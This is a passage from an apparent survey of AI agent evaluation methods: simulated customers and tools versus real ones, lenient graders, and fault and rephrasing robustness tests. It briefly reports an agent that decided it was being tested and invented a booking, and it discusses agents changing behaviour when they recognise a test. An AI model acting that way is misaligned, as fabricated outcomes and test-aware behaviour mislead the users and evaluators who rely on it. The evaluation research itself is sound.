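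Zhou and colleagues largely avoided this problem by basing each task's difficulty on its results with all 31 simulators, most of which they ran several times.

### Differences between groups of participants

Seshadri and colleagues recruited two groups in the United States: White participants who described their everyday English as mostly Standard American, and Black participants who described theirs as mostly African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The agent passed 50.6% of the tasks with the Standard American English group and 39.4% with the AAVE group. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the Standard American English group and 20.3 for the AAVE group. The difference in success remained clear after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, with odds of success about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English.

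The gap was widest among participants aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), though only 22 people in that age group spoke AAVE. All participants in the other countries were aged 18 to 34, and the table compares them with Americans in the same age range.

| Participants aged 18–34 | Pass rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
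| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| United States, AAVE | 41.0% | 18.9 |

The differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance, but those between the two American groups were not. The 50% τ-bench score obtained with the simulator was, on average, almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English but about 11 points too high for speakers of AAVE, so a single simulated customer can't represent both groups.

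The study does not show why the agent did worse with AAVE speakers. The agent took the right action with the wrong details in 39.0% of their conversations, compared with 25.2% for the other group, yet the two groups' messages were almost equally long and polite. Seshadri and colleagues did not measure how much dialect the participants used when they typed. Because they recruited by race and dialect together, they also can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups.

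### Attempts to fix the simulator with a better prompt

Zhou and colleagues tested a new prompt on 50 tasks to try to make GPT-5-mini a less polite and less forthcoming simulator. They instructed it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back, and show frustration after errors.

| GPT-5-mini as the customer | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
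|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages that express emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibration error | | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulator became less polite and held back more information, as intended. But it expressed too much uncertainty, used even more dashes and showed less emotion, although the prompt had asked for more. The agent's pass rate also moved further from its rate with human users. The calibration error is imprecise because there were only 50 tasks, and Zhou and colleagues regard the experiment as a first attempt, not as proof that prompting can't work.

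Seshadri and colleagues had mixed results with a narrower change, telling GPT-4o to use polite phrases at most once or twice in a conversation. The agent's pass rate fell from 50.0% to 46.7%. The calibration error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and 6.2 for Indian participants but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Eleven of the 18 tasks also moved to a different level of difficulty, which they took as a sign that the prompt affects how hard a task is. Chance alone could have produced most of this movement. If an agent has a 60% chance of passing a task, its number of passes will differ between two sets of five runs about three times out of four, even with the same prompt.

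In a third experiment, the simulator had a typical name and home city from India, Kenya or Nigeria. This reduced the calibration error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, increased it for Kenyans by 8.6 and made almost no difference for Nigerians.

### Mistakes by the agent and mistakes by the customer

A participant who misreads the script and asks for the wrong size of shoe will fail the task even if the agent does everything right, so a lower score with people doesn't always mean the agent handles them badly. Seshadri and colleagues manually reviewed 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator, matched by difficulty, to decide who was at fault in each.

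| Cause of the failure | With people | With the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 24.5% | 48.9% |
| Customer | 62.2% | 40.0% |
| Both | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| Other | 2.2% | 8.9% |

If these shares hold for all the failed conversations, the agent alone caused about 13 failures in every 100 conversations with people and about 24 in every 100 with the simulator. The agent's lower score with people in this study would then be due to the participants' mistakes rather than its own. But the agent may not have handled people any better, since a customer's mistake can ruin a task before the agent can make one.

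*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) found a different pattern in the human conversations that Zhou and colleagues had collected. It analysed 483 of the 495 conversations, leaving out those on tasks that a later version of the benchmark had dropped, and also ran the same tasks with three new simulators that had ordinary prompts. A language model assigned each failure to the agent, the customer or the test environment. The researchers had checked its labels in three batches of 100 conversations and corrected only one in the last batch.

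| Customer | Tasks passed | Customers' share of failures | Pass rate without failures by customers or the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61% | 21% | 75% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 70% | 29% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 40% | 9% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 35% | 53% |

Here people caused only about a fifth of the failures. Customers' mistakes made the agent fail about 8 of every 100 conversations with people and about 9 of every 100 with GPT 5.4 Mini, so the participants' mistakes can't explain why the agent did better with that simulator. When Kantharuban and Mueller removed all failures the agent didn't cause, the gap shrank from 9 points to 6. They warn that this compares different selections of conversations, because different tasks drop out for people and for simulators.

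Before counting failures, Zhou and colleagues filtered out participants who had played their part badly, which may explain much of the difference between 21% and 62%. The two studies also labelled failures differently, as Seshadri and colleagues had no separate category for the test environment. Their 62% has a margin of error of about 14 points because it comes from only 45 conversations.

Simulators are not always lenient. The table also shows that the agent passed far fewer tasks with two of the three simulators than with people. The test environment caused most of the failures with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, and without those failures the agent passed more often than with people. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small, older model, the agent passed less often than with people even without the failures caused by the environment.

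How much participants' mistakes should count against an agent depends on what the score is for. Some of these mistakes come from misreading the script, which real customers don't have. But real customers do give the wrong order number or forget half of what they wanted, and a good agent would catch some of these mistakes by checking before it acts. Excluding every failure caused by a participant's mistake would therefore make the test easier than serving real customers.

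### Simulators that answer only what the agent asks

*AppWorld-UL* provides the strongest evidence that the choice of simulator need not matter much. It tested the GPT-5.5 agent with three models as the simulated user. The agent passed 39.2% of the tasks with GPT-4.1, 41.8% with GPT-5.5 and 44.5% with GPT-5. With 516 tasks, chance could explain a spread of this size.

Chen, Trivedi and colleagues achieved this stability by limiting the simulator's choices. For each task, they listed questions the agent might need to ask, with the user's answer to each. The simulator checks each of the agent's messages against this list. If a message matches a question, the simulator gives the answer in its own words. Otherwise, it deflects, for example by telling the agent to decide for itself. It does not volunteer information and, unlike the simulated customer in τ-bench, does not decide when the conversation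 ends.

This design removes the behavior that probably did the most to make simulated customers easy for agents to handle. It also lets the grader check whether the agent asked every necessary question, so an agent that guesses correctly instead of asking does not get full credit. The researchers reviewed 312 of the simulator's replies and judged four to be wrong.

But three simulators can agree with one another and still differ from people. All three came from OpenAI, and Chen and his co-workers tested no human users. Their simulated user always understands the question and answers it truthfully, whereas Daiki Johnson's human counterpart replied "I am not sure" when the agent asked about the order. The method also needs a complete list of what the user knows, which suits tasks where the designers removed a known piece of information. A customer who haggles or changes their mind would be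 harder to describe with such a list. Each task took Chen and his co-workers about six hours to design, implement and check.

### Simulators modelled on real conversations

Another remedy is to copy the habits of real people. Kantharuban and Mueller built a system called CUE (Calibrated User Embeddings) from about 170,000 conversations, most of them customer service dialogues. For each conversation, a language model compared what the person wrote with what four simulators would have written at the same point, and with what other people had written in other conversations. It then used the differences to write short instructions about behaviour and style. Some were conditional, such as how the person reacts if the agent repeats a question.

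CUE then learned to turn a conversation into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the user's manner, and to turn such a list back into instructions. It can imitate a person from a past conversation or generate a new list to create a new customer. The instructions go into the prompt of an ordinary language model, together with eight example messages from similar conversations. The training did not use the agent's pass rates, so any improvement in calibration is a side effect of more realistic behaviour.

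The improvement depended on which model simulated the customers. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, the new customers made by CUE raised the agent's pass rate from 40% to 73%. That was 12 points from the human figure of 61% instead of 21, but the simulator was now too lenient instead of too harsh. With GPT 5.4 Mini, the pass rate barely changed and stayed about 10 points too high. With Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 40% to 29%, further from the human figure.

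A simulator can sound human and still produce pass rates far from human ones, as the rival method PPol shows. PPol generates personas and refines them until their conversations resemble real ones. With GPT 5.4 Mini, its customers were harder for a judge model to tell from people than those of any other method. But the agent passed only 39% of its tasks with them, 22 points below its pass rate with people. With the ordinary prompt, the pass rate was 9 points above the human one. Kantharuban and Mueller recommend that evaluators compare pass rates with human ones directly and not rely on how natural a simulator sounds. The comparison of methods slightly favoured CUE in one respect, because its simulators received example messages and those of some competitors did not.

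### Small human checks

Simulators remain far cheaper than people. Zhou and colleagues suggest using them for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers each subject area and includes both easy and hard tasks. Evaluators would report whether the agents' ranking and the main conclusions hold.

The ranking matters most to someone choosing between agents, but neither human study tested it, because each used a single agent with people. The ranking would still be right if simulators raised every agent's score by the same 10 points, but not if they helped mainly the agents that never ask questions. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their work with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and found that the simulators kept roughly the same order on the User-Sim Index. But they compared those results to the human conversations with GPT-5.2, so the test doesn't show how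 people would have got on with Gemini.

A human check also needs enough conversations. With 100 conversations, a pass rate near 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points, as large as many of the gaps these studies found. A check of that size could identify the most lenient simulators but could not show which of two closely matched agents is better.

### Whether measures of realism catch bad simulators

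Evaluators who can't afford a human check may rely on a published measure of how realistic a simulator is. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind the User-Sim Index, tested whether such measures detect a bad simulator. They started from real sessions in which people worked with agents to make things such as web apps, games and designs. A simulator replayed each session twice, once normally and once with a deliberate fault. The ten faults included approving broken work, stopping too early, stating every requirement at the start, pursuing the wrong goal and favouring a particular agent. A good measure should give the faulty version a lower score.

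Of three earlier sets of measures, those from SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six of the ten faults, and those from VISTA detected five. None detected favouritism towards one agent, which directly distorts a ranking. One VISTA measure almost always gave higher scores to groups of simulators that approved broken work than to normal groups.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also tested the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index by checking how often it scored a group of 100 normal sessions above a group of 100 faulty ones. The index was right 61% of the time when the faulty simulators stated every requirement at the start and 55% when they approved broken work, compared with 50% for guessing. Early disclosure is one of the habits the index was meant to detect. However, its designers built it for customer service conversations, and building a web app involves longer and more varied exchanges.

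The new measures that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose caught all ten faults. These measures check whether simulated users rank agents as real users do, whether simulated users as a group behave like real ones, and whether each replay keeps to the original person's goal, requirements and manner. The same researchers chose the faults and designed the measures, which partly explains the perfect result. Even so, the group-level measures missed simulators that stopped too early. The normal simulators talked for longer than real users did, so cutting the conversations short made them look more realistic.

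Zhou, Hsu and colleagues applied the new measures to six simulators, and none came first on all three. The simulator from SimulatorArena agreed most closely with real users about which agents were better, while one they had built themselves behaved most like real users.

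## Simulated tools compared with real ones: ToolBench and its successors

An agent that checks the weather or books a hotel depends on services that other companies run. These services are awkward to use live in a test because their owners charge for them and limit the number of requests. The owners also change the services and sometimes close them down, so the same agent can score differently in tests run months apart. Many evaluators therefore simulate at least some of the tools.

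Simulated tools, like simulated customers, can be too forgiving, but researchers have hardly measured how often this happens. The most direct comparison with live tools, from 2025, suggests that an ordinary language model simulating the tools may instead have made the tasks too hard.

### From live services to a trained imitation

ToolBench, released in 2023, gave agents live tools from RapidAPI, an online marketplace for APIs (interfaces that let one program request data or actions from another). The tools often broke. In one published run, an agent asked for a phone's specifications and received a web page reporting an internal server error. StableToolBench, which followed in 2024, answered calls from a cache of recorded responses where it could and used a language model to generate the rest. This kept every tool available, but a generated response may differ from what the real service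 would have returned.

Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, trained MirrorAPI, a small model with about 7 billion parameters, to imitate the real services more closely. They had a language model write realistic requests, sent 200 to each working API on RapidAPI and recorded the responses. They discarded most of the failed calls but kept about 10,000 caused by faulty requests, so that MirrorAPI would learn to return errors. With some extra examples written by GPT-4o, the training data covered 95,272 calls to 7,437 APIs.

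Guo and colleagues then tested MirrorAPI and GPT-4o on recorded calls to APIs that were not in the training data. A judge model rated how well each response fitted the API's documentation and the request. They also compared each simulated response with the real one using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short word sequences two texts share.

| Calls to APIs outside the training data | GPT-4o | MirrorAPI |
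|---|---|---|
| Successful calls, judge's rating out of 10 | 5.93 | 6.86 |
| Failed calls, judge's rating out of 10 | 2.06 | 8.28 |
| Successful calls, BLEU | 13.4 | 35.6 |
| Failed calls, BLEU | 10.7 | 89.9 |

GPT-4o did worst on calls that the real service had rejected. MirrorAPI did very well on them, probably in part because error messages follow a few standard forms. On successful calls to unfamiliar APIs, even MirrorAPI's responses shared little wording with the real ones.

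### The same tasks with real and simulated tools

Similar responses matter only if they lead to similar scores, so Guo and colleagues also ran agents with the real APIs, with GPT-4o as the simulator, and with MirrorAPI. Many of the APIs in StableToolBench's tasks had disappeared, so they had GPT-4o write new tasks that each required several working APIs. They tried these with live tools, removed every task in which a tool was unavailable, and kept 158. Three models then each attempted the tasks with two methods, one that works step by step and one that can go back and try a different path after a failure.

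Guo and colleagues plotted the pass rates but did not tabulate them. They write that the results with MirrorAPI closely matched those with real tools, while "the performance of gpt-4o in simulated environments is significantly lower". This most likely means that agents passed fewer tasks when GPT-4o simulated the tools, in which case a developer who used it as the simulator would have underestimated the agents. It could also mean that GPT-4o imitated the tools less accurately.

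They do not explain why. GPT-4o's invented data may have been incomplete or inconsistent. If a search returns a made-up product number and the next tool doesn't recognise it, the agent cannot finish, however well it chose its calls.

The experiment also had little chance of detecting leniency. Guo and colleagues removed tasks with unavailable tools, which made the comparison fair to the live environment but also removed many of the cases where a simulator might answer and a real service would not. Most of the APIs were probably in MirrorAPI's training data too, so the close match is weaker evidence about new ones. Each agent attempted each of the 158 tasks only once, so a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

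Broken tools can substantially lower an agent's score. Guo and colleagues regraded the runs that ToolBench's developers had published, all made with live tools. In those runs, ToolLLaMA, a model trained to use tools, passed 8.4% of the tasks when it worked step by step. It passed 22.8% when the tools were simulated by a version of MirrorAPI that had extra training on StableToolBench's recordings. Guo and colleagues attribute the lower live scores partly to failing tools. The two sets of runs may also have used different versions of ToolLLaMA, so the simulator may not account for the whole 14-point gap.

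Whether that gap counts as leniency depends on what the score is for. A test of skill should not penalize the agent for a server error, which isn't its fault, but a customer who relies on the agent still doesn't get an answer.

Removing failures can also change which agent looks better. In the old live runs, GPT-4 passed 14.3% of the tasks when it worked step by step and 18.5% when it could go back and try another path. With the simulator, the newer GPT-4o passed 32.0% step by step and 30.9% when it could go back, so the ability to go back gave no advantage. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents had less need to retry because fewer tools failed. An evaluator who used only the simulator could conclude that a feature built for unreliable tools was useless.

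### One bad request

*SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a simulated tool accepting a call that it should have rejected. An agent calls a tool that calculates business figures for a period, but it swaps the dates, so the period starts on 31 January 2024 and ends on 1 January 2024. Both dates are in the correct format. The simulated tool marks the call as successful and returns data instead of an error.

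A language model could easily make this mistake, because the agent is clearly requesting the figures for January and a model trained to be helpful can invent some. The agent then puts the invented figures in a report, and a grader that checks only whether the report is complete marks the run as passed.

A real service with a date check would return an error. A good agent would then correct the swap and resend the request in one extra step, while a weaker one might repeat the same call or give up. The lenient simulator therefore helps the weaker agent more. Some real services are less strict, though, and might return an empty list, which the agent could mistake for a month without sales.

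Castellani and colleagues may have written the wrong response in this example on purpose, because they tested their checking system with deliberately mismatched calls and responses. But a developer could cause the same fault by accident with instructions like those Guo and colleagues gave MirrorAPI, which told the simulator to leave the error field empty and produce a useful response "even if the input parameters are incorrect". MirrorAPI often returned errors anyway, because it had learned from real failures. Guo and colleagues do not specify whether GPT-4o received the same instructions. If it did, the instructions may explain part of its low rating on failed calls.

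Tool errors greatly affect scores. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a test of 12 models on 507 business tasks. On average, 77.5% of a model's failed runs involved a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search from which the agent did not recover. A simulator that hid such errors would remove the most common reason for failure in that benchmark.

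### Replaying recorded responses

One way to keep a simulator from inventing answers is to replay real ones. In *Firefly*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model explore 993 real tools on 240 servers and recorded every call and response. They then wrote tasks that those responses could answer. One task is to find out whether amazon.com or netflix.com was registered first, and by how many years. Solving it takes two calls to a tool that looks up registration records, and the simulator has the recorded output of both.

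When an agent makes a call, the simulator searches its recordings for an identical call and replays the output. If it finds only similar calls, a language model replays a recording when the calls mean the same thing, writes a new response based on the recordings when they differ in a small detail, and returns an error when they differ in substance. Lu and colleagues counted these outcomes over 16 evaluations of a small model, one before training and 15 at different stages of it.

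| What the simulator did | Share of 124,765 calls |
|---|---|
| Replayed the output of an identical call | 33.1% |
| Replayed the output of an equivalent call | 18.4% |
| Wrote a response based on similar calls | 13.8% |
| Returned an error | 34.7% |

Lu and colleagues report that 78.9% of the responses that reached the agent were byte-for-byte copies of real output. That figure excludes errors, and the copies make up 51.5% of all calls.

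The frequent errors make it harder for an agent to pass by luck, but they can also make the simulator too strict, because it blocks valid routes to the answer that nobody recorded. Lu and colleagues argue that this is rare because the errors fall mostly on wrong calls. They report that only 13.8% of calls in successful runs differed in a major way from the recorded ones, compared with 66.8% in failed runs.

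This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a run can also fail with many unusual calls when the simulator blocks a valid route. To identify these runs, someone would have to send a sample of the rejected calls to the live servers and check which ones return useful results.

The simulator might also be too lenient with calls that are nearly right. When it searches for similar calls, it puts those from the task's known solution first, because some tools give a different output every time and the grader checks for the answer from one particular recording. If the language model then treats a slightly wrong request as equivalent to one of these calls, the agent receives the response it needs. Lu and colleagues see no sign of such leaks, since calls that differed greatly from the recordings were mostly associated with failure, but this does not rule out help for calls with small mistakes.

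Scores changed modestly when Lu and colleagues replaced the language model behind both the simulator and the grader. Switching to Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised pass@1 by 4.2 percentage points on average, while switching to a larger model from the original family lowered pass@1 by about one point. Because they changed both components together, the results do not show which one was responsible.

Replaying stored responses works best for tools that only look things up. Lu and colleagues started with about 3,000 servers, of which roughly 900 offered any tools, and excluded those that required a login or kept state between calls. A hotel booking system does both. If an agent cancels a room, the next search should show the room as free, and a response stored before the cancellation would be wrong.

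### Checking a request before answering it

In SynthTools, by Castellani and colleagues, a language model invents both the tools and their responses. Before the simulator answers a call, ordinary code checks the tool's name, the required fields and the type of each value. A language model then checks whether the values make sense together and fit the current state of the simulated world. If either check fails, the simulator returns an error.

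The swapped dates would pass the first check, because both values have the right type. Only the second check could catch them, so preventing this kind of leniency still depends on a language model. The developer of a single tool could write a rule that the start date must come first, but writing such rules by hand would be much harder for the 73,883 tools in SynthTools.

To measure the simulator's accuracy, Castellani and colleagues sent it a mixture of valid and faulty calls, checked 200 responses by hand, and judged 94% of them correct. They also had it imitate 20 tools from ACEBench, a benchmark whose tools run as ordinary code, and its responses agreed with the code in 151 of 161 calls. Most of the mismatches came from the order of the checks, such as whether a tool verifies the user's identity before or after examining the request.

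An error rate of 6% per call can add up over a long task. One of the example tasks, a refund for a product with a defective screen, takes eight calls. If each response had a 94% chance of being right, independently of the others, all eight would be right only 61% of the time. The true figure for ordinary tasks may be higher, since many of the test calls were deliberately difficult.

A second language model reviews the simulator's responses and removes tools that the simulator handles badly. It judged 680 of 698 cases correctly, and Castellani and colleagues report that it never accepted a wrong response. About 14% of the tools failed the review, which left the 73,883. The filtering makes the remaining tools more dependable, but they may also be simpler to imitate than those an agent would use in practice. Apart from the ACEBench tools, the simulator cannot be compared with anything outside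 it, because the services do not exist. Castellani and colleagues built SynthTools mainly to train agents and consider hand-built environments and real APIs better suited to evaluation.

### Forgiving checks at the end of a run

A lenient grader can pass a run that achieved nothing, even if every tool responds realistically. Guo and colleagues graded the StableToolBench runs in two ways. GPT-4o, using the method that can backtrack, scored 30.9% on the benchmark's usual pass rate and 45.3% on a second measure based only on whether the final answer covered the whole request.

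The second measure came from a model that Guo and colleagues had trained on verdicts by GPT models. They had told the GPT models not to be harsh and to assume that the information in an answer was accurate unless the answer contained a severe error. An agent could therefore pass by making up a plausible answer to every part of the request. This measure is useful for finding incomplete answers, but it would not catch the invented January figures.

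The do-nothing agent is a more extreme case. It passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks by leaving the database untouched, while the GPT-4o agent passed 35%. Zhu and colleagues found this while developing the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of questions for people who build or use agent benchmarks.

τ-bench's impossible requests still measure something. The GPT-4o agent must have failed some of the tasks that the idle agent passed, presumably because it made a change that the airline's rules forbid. A low score can therefore reveal an agent that does too much, but a pass doesn't show that the agent read the rules, looked up the ticket or told the customer anything. The 38% applies to the original tasks and may not hold for Sierra's corrected version.

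Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had graders that could score an agent incorrectly, and seven had tasks that allowed shortcuts or were impossible. Under the checklist, a grader that compares the final state of a database should accept every state that a successful agent could leave and check parts of the database that the task should not affect. The right state should also be hard to reach by accident.

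The design of ThinkingBox, the test system in Microsoft's account, follows much of this advice. In one task, a customer asks for a quiet hotel room, away from the lifts and ice machines. The agent finds the booking and reports that it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty. A grader that checked only the conversation might pass this run, but ThinkingBox fails it because the final database doesn't match the expected one.

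The agent must also mark the customer's support ticket as solved and record the right reason, so an agent that does nothing fails. Requiring the agent to record why it refused would also make a do-nothing agent fail τ-bench's impossible requests.

Microsoft gives two versions of the check for this task. One compares the whole database with the expected state, and the other examines only the special request and the ticket. The partial check would pass an agent that added the request and then cancelled someone else's booking. The full comparison would catch the cancellation, but it might fail an agent that added a harmless extra note. For requirements with no fixed wording, such as telling the customer that a quiet room is not guaranteed, a language model answers one narrow yes-or-no question.

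Simulated tools can be unrealistic even when a benchmark checks the final state. ThinkingBox's hotel system is a program with invented records. If it accepted a request that a real hotel system would reject, the database would match the expected state and the run would pass.

### One test, built in Singapore and Korea

In 2026, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea built the same test twice. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes 12 office and customer service tasks, six designed by each institute, in which an agent has to handle private information correctly. In one task, the agent has to schedule a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the previous meeting without revealing that its own company is considering legal action.

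Each institute ran all 12 tasks on its own system, ten times with each of three unnamed models. Singapore used imitation tools or real software on its own machines. Korea also ran some software locally but connected to live services where a local copy was impractical. For example, its agents posted messages in a real Slack workspace. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent met every correctness and safety requirement.

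| Tasks and model | Singapore's system | Korea's system |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's tasks, Model A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore's tasks, Model B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore's tasks, Model C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea's tasks, Model A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea's tasks, Model B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea's tasks, Model C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six pairs differ by less than five points. On Korea's tasks, the small differences come partly from 17 runs that Singapore stopped at a limit and excluded from its results. If those runs count as failures, the two systems' scores are within two points of each other for every model.

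The remaining pair, Model B on Singapore's tasks, differs by 23.3 points. Nearly all of this gap is in correctness, because the model handled information safely in at least 98% of runs on both systems. Model C's combined scores for correctness and safety on Korea's tasks were almost the same, but it completed the tasks correctly in 65.4% of the runs that Singapore counted and in 50.0% of Korea's own.

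Baek and colleagues take the differences as a sign of how hard it is to reproduce a result on a separately built system. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of live tools, because the institutes also used different limits on run length and different ways for the agent to reach the simulated user. Their systems also shared many locally run tools, so this was not a clean comparison of live and simulated tools.

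A simulation can also mislead if an agent recognises it as a test and changes its behaviour. In the run records for the flight-booking task, one agent could not open an external booking site, decided that it was in a test environment and invented a reservation. It then planned to add the imaginary flights to the calendar. An agent that does this only when it recognises a test would look worse than it is, while one that takes more care in such cases would look better. Baek and colleagues found that agents rarely showed explicit awareness of being tested, and only in this task.

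### What live tools add and what they cost

Live tools respond to bad requests in ways that their documentation doesn't always mention. They can be slow, refuse requests when they receive too many, or return a page of code instead of an answer. Evaluators can deliberately add some of these faults to a simulation, but only the ones they think of.

The main drawback of real tools is that nobody can repeat the test exactly. The answer to a question about a share price changes from day to day, and a comparison between two agents is unfair if a service fails during only one agent's runs. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist therefore recommends freezing the environment when a benchmark is released. If a benchmark depends on outside services, it should detect interruptions and stop the evaluation, so that they do not count as the agent's failures.

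Live tools can also do harm, because an agent that sends a real email or cancels a real order may not be able to undo it. This is partly why the Singapore and Korean institutes ran most of their tools locally. Local tools also let them set the dates in emails and calendars to fit each story.

For tools that only look things up, an evaluator could combine the two by running the full test on recorded responses while sending a small sample of calls to the live services. Counting the calls that the simulator accepts but the service rejects would measure leniency, and counting the reverse would measure harshness. Guo and colleagues came close to measuring leniency with their recorded failures, but they rated how well each response fitted the documentation instead of counting how often GPT-4o had answered a call that the real service refused. Such a count would still not show how many points leniency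 adds to an agent's score. Measuring that would require running the same agents with simulated and live tools, and keeping the tasks in which the live tools reject a request or fail.

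## Faults, rephrasings and hostile content: ReliabilityBench and related tests

Instead of waiting for live tools to fail, an evaluator can add trouble to a test on purpose and compare the agent's score with and without it. If a score reflects ability, a harmless change to a task should barely move it, and realistic trouble should lower it gradually. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, take this standard from aviation and other safety-critical engineering, where a robust system loses performance step by step and does not fail abruptly. They measure robustness as

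robustness = min(score with the change / score without it, 1)

An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. In tests of 15 models on two benchmarks, large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability here also includes consistency between runs and how well a model predicts its own failures.

Evaluators change tests in three ways. They reword the request, which should not change the result. They introduce tool faults, in which a tool times out, returns part of an answer or changes its format, so the agent may need extra steps. They also add hostile content, which is text planted where the agent will read it. A good agent finishes the user's task without following the planted instructions.

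### ReliabilityBench

Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, combined rewording, tool faults and repeated runs in a single measure with three settings. The number of runs, k, is how many times in a row the agent has to pass a task. The rewording level, ε, starts at 0 for the original request. At 0.1 the request has synonyms, other date formats and a different order, and at 0.2 it also has irrelevant details, paraphrases and corrections in the middle. The fault level, λ, is roughly the share of tool calls that fail. The measure is

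R(k, ε, λ) = average over all tasks of pass^k, with rewording at level ε and faults at level λ

so R(1, 0, 0) is an ordinary benchmark score. The grader checks only the final state, which leaves the agent free to take a different route when the wording changes or a tool fails.

One task is to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris on 5 January 2026 for a passenger called Bob. The database has two flights, BA-200 for 500 and AA-500 for 300. In the clean version, the agent searches, holds AA-500 and confirms it in Bob's name. A reworded request might replace "cheapest" with "lowest-priced" and add that Bob has never seen the Louvre, but the right booking is still AA-500.

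At λ = 0.2, each tool call has a 17.5% chance of a fault, so an agent that makes five calls has a 62% chance of at least one. If the search times out, the agent can repeat it. A partial response is more dangerous because the agent has no sign that a flight is missing. If the list contains only BA-200, the agent may book the seat for 500 and report success, and the grader then fails the run because the reservation is wrong.

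Gupta tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each model ran in ReAct, a scaffold that alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and in Reflexion, which adds a step where the model reflects on its failures. With heavier rewording, Gemini's pass rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1% (from 155 to 141 passes out of 160) and GPT-4o's from 95.0% to 88.75%. Chance would rarely produce a drop as large as Gemini's if the runs were independent, but they covered only 20 tasks, so a few awkward paraphrases could account for much of it.

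The results on faults are harder to use. Gupta reports that faults lowered the pass rate by 7.5 points with ReAct and 10.0 with Reflexion, but the tables give exactly the same drops for rewording. In a separate experiment with the same mix of faults, agents passed 96.25% of their runs, so the faults had hardly any effect. Among the single types of fault tested in that experiment, rate limits, in which a service refuses a call because it has received too many, lowered the pass rate the most, but the result differed from that for mixed faults by two runs out of 80.

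Gupta also reports that the share of tasks passed twice in a row fell from 96.88% under clean conditions to 84.0% with rewording and faults together. Each condition had 40 pairs of runs per model, which can only give multiples of 2.5%, so at least one step in the calculation must differ from the description. The tables also don't support the claim that single-run scores overstate reliability by 20–40%, since the largest gap they show between passing once and passing twice is 12.5 points. ReliabilityBench is therefore more useful as a design than as a measurement of how much faults matter.

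### Faults that look like answers

The partial flight list is dangerous because it looks like a normal response. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often agents notice such faults, testing six models on 24 multi-step tasks in a total of 1,920 runs. In most runs, the harness inserted one fault. It made a tool time out, removed a tool, rejected a call as if a parameter had been renamed, or returned a wrong value in the right format.

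The agents treated the response as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error message and in 58.8% of runs with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs with no inserted fault, partly because the environments produce some errors themselves. Telling the agents in the prompt to check every result did not change how often they noticed faults. Reasoning models, which think at length before they answer, noticed fewer faults than ordinary models from the same families. They changed their plans more often after a fault, but recovered no more often.

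To measure recovery, Kraishan checked whether a run with a fault ended in the same state as the same model's run without one. Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time, so a mismatch after a fault was often due to ordinary variation between runs. Removing a tool was the only fault that clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9%.

An agent cannot always be expected to notice a wrong value. Kraishan changed numbers by 20 to 60 percent. A change of that size could cut the price of BA-200 from 500 to 250 and make it look like the cheapest flight. The agent would have no reason to doubt the price unless another tool showed the true one. *SSCBench* (2026) therefore uses only faults that the agent can discover before relying on the false fact, and inserts them only after the agent has solved the clean version of the task.

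*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) alters recorded responses from real tools in 12 ways, such as making a value a week out of date. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. Most failures came from agents confidently using a wrong response, and few came from crashes.

### Recovery from errors: CRITICTOOL

An agent that notices an error still has to choose a sensible next step. In *CRITICTOOL*, Huang, Fang and colleagues (2025) first examined how models handled errors on four existing tool benchmarks. GPT-4o recovered from 54% of its errors on one benchmark but from less than 30% on the other three.

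They then built 2,740 examples, most of which stop just after an error and require the model to continue. If the model made the error, such as by choosing the wrong tool or argument, it should recognise and correct the mistake. If the service failed, the model should retry the call a limited number of times. If the retries also fail, it should move on to a part of the task it can still do, or stop and ask the user for help.

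| Score out of 100 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects its own errors | 78.7 | 81.6 | 79.5 |
| Corrects a wrong choice of tool | 86.1 | 84.9 | 82.3 |
| Retries a failed call | 21.0 | 38.2 | 63.1 |
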